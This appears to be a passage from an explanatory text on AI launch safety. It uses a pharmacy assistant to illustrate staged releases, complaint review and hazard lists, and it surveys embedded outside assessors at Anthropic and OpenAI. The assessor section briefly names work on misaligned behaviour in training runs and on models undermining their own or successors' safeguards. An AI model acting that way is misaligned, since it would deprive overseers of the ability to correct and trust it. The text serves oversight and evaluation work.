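The power to stop a launch can also become less effective if it is overused. If the person who holds it stops every second launch over a vague worry, teams will start to hide their worries. One compromise is to let that person delay a launch for a week without proof but require evidence for any longer delay.

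### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits the damage from hazards that nobody listed. OpenAI releases its models in stages. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company first tests them in isolated environments during research, then uses them internally under close monitoring, then releases them to the public.

Suppose the pharmacy expects 100,000 people to use its assistant, and each month one user in 500 would receive a medicine that the doctor has stopped. A full launch would affect about 200 people in the first month. A first stage with 1,000 users would affect about two. But if only one affected customer in ten complains, the chance that the team hears of even one case is:

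**Chance of a complaint = 1 − (1 − 0.002 × 0.1)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18%**

The first stage would probably pass without a complaint, and the team would open the assistant to everyone. But a month without complaints is weak evidence of safety unless someone actively looks for problems. The pharmacy could compare each week's orders with the changes that arrive on Friday, which would reveal nearly every case, but this check works only for a hazard the team already suspects. To find other hazards, someone could phone a random selection of customers and ask what happened with their last order.

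Early users may also differ from later ones. People who volunteer for a trial are likely to be comfortable with technology, and a month is too short for anyone to become emotionally dependent on the assistant.

### Reading reports without fixed categories

Most complaint forms have a menu of categories, which has the same weakness as the pruned fault trees. The pharmacy's menu might offer "delivery", "payment", "rude reply" and "other". A daughter who finds her father's old tablets in a package could easily choose "delivery", because a courier brought them. The manager would then see a slight rise in delivery problems and call the courier company.

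Someone on the team should therefore read a random sample of reports in the customers' own words before sorting them. If the sample isn't random, the angriest and strangest messages will get all the attention. The evidence for this practice is indirect. OpenAI recognised the GPT-4o problem partly from early users' feedback, after its planned tests had missed it. Reading reports also takes time. The reports come mainly from customers, so pharmacists, couriers and relatives need a way to report problems too.

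### Why incidents alone make a lopsided list

When something goes wrong, the team should add the hazard to its list, write a test for it, and run that test on every later version. The description should be broad enough to cover similar failures but specific enough to test. For example, "The assistant orders from a record older than the doctor's latest decision" covers other customers and other medicines, and an engineer can test it by changing a record after the assistant has read it. "Mr Patel received his old blood pressure tablets" is too narrow, and "wrong order" is too vague to test.

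A list that grows only in this way will have the same bias as human memory. Suppose that in one year 40 customers receive a stopped medicine and 4 complain, while 6 receive an insulting reply and all 6 complain. If the team divides its testing time in proportion to complaints, insults get 60% of it, although stopped medicines affect nearly seven times as many people and could kill someone.

The imbalance can then reinforce itself. When a team runs more tests for insults, it finds more insults, which seem to justify still more tests. The most recent failure is also the easiest to remember, so a team may spend months preventing a repeat of it.

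One remedy is to review the whole list on dates fixed in advance, regardless of recent events. Another is to reserve part of the testing budget, perhaps a fifth, for hazards that have never caused an incident. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI models, has tried a regular review. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a set four-week period, and METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for a new model.

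### Assessors with access inside the company

Outsiders can notice hazards that a team no longer notices, but only if they have enough access. Testers have traditionally received a model for a short time before its release. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside teams that choose their own methods but assess a particular capability. This can improve testing for a known risk without identifying new ones.

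In autumn 2026, two companies began letting outside assessors work in-house. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a six-person team from METR. OpenAI followed in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

| Assessor | What it examines | Room to look for unlisted hazards |
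|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Broad, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Broad, but only within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can point out gaps in those tests |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models undermine their own or their successors' safeguards | Narrow, with four set questions |
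| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Unclear, since it mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

METR's agreement with OpenAI comes closest to an explicit search for omissions. According to OpenAI's text, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look for failures that "existing tests and monitors may have missed" and will set its own priorities within the chosen run. Apollo Research has six people on site for four months, more than many product teams could spare for safety. But *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes an investigation of one kind of hazard, so a completely different problem could go unnoticed.

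The right to publish matters because a company can ignore a private warning. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can remove information in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had worked under more restrictive terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have blocked their review, although it neither did so nor removed anything.

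OpenAI's terms are stricter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce staff have six weeks and that OpenAI decides whether to give them any access beyond what it has already agreed to. They will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about it. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the full findings. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce and Apollo can both tell the public how such limits affected their conclusions.

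Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could use, but harder to defend for a flaw that is already hurting customers who could stop using the product if they knew about it.

METR's first results from inside Anthropic show that an outsider with good access can reach a different conclusion from the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. That hazard was already on Anthropic's list, so the disagreement is not evidence that embedded assessors find new hazards.

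Readers also have to take much of METR's work on trust. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, in a related assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time on that assessment for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews.

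Critics doubt that such small teams can restrain a large company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that it has close social ties to AI company employees, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR takes no payment from the companies for its assessments, which addresses one concern about its independence but not these objections. Safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's programme fell far short of the employee-level access that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

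Most of these assessors study what models do during training and inside AI companies, so they would be unlikely to examine a pharmacy's repeat orders. The partnership described in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) may come closer to examining ordinary products, because Accenture, a consulting firm, knows how businesses use AI. Anthropic hopes embedded evaluators will "identify blind spots", but acknowledges there are no standards yet for their access or reporting.

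The pharmacy could try the idea cheaply by inviting a pharmacist from another company to spend a week reading complaints and talking to staff, without giving them a list of topics. The pharmacist should write down their concerns before seeing the team's hazard list, and send those concerns to the board as well as to the product manager.

### Deadlines and competitors

All these practices take time, and those that could change a launch date face the most pressure. A team can nearly always find 20 minutes to write down hazards, but finding another month for a staged release is much harder once the marketing department has booked advertisements. Outside testers also face time pressure. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* describes METR's concern in 2025 that it had less time with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models than with earlier ones.

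Competition can make a harmful launch profitable. An earlier calculation compared the expected loss from a faulty release with the cost of delay. But a company often bears only part of the loss, because some of it falls on customers and other people. From the company's point of view, a delay is worthwhile only if:

**chance of a fault × loss × share the company bears > the company's cost of delay**

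Suppose the assistant has a 25% chance of a fault that would cause a loss of £400,000, so the expected loss is £100,000. The pharmacy chain would bear half of that, or £50,000. Delaying the launch by a month would cost it £60,000, including £45,000 in profit from customers who would go to a rival, so the chain does better by launching. But those customers would still have a pharmacy, and the rival would gain most of the profit the chain lost. The delay would therefore cost everyone combined only about £15,000 and avoid an expected loss of £100,000, provided that the rival's product is safe.

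The product team's goodwill does little to change those figures. Laws that make the company pay for more of the harm would raise its share of the loss, and rules that also bind its rivals would lower the cost of waiting. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the second approach in September 2026, when he proposed that every leading AI company accept embedded evaluators. OpenAI's narrower programme shows how differently two companies can carry out a similar promise when nobody can enforce it.

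A team can at least settle its own rules early. Months before the launch, few people will object to a rule that the first stage stops if any customer receives a medicine they had been taken off. In the final week, when posters are already in the shops, someone is likely to suggest that one case doesn't prove anything.
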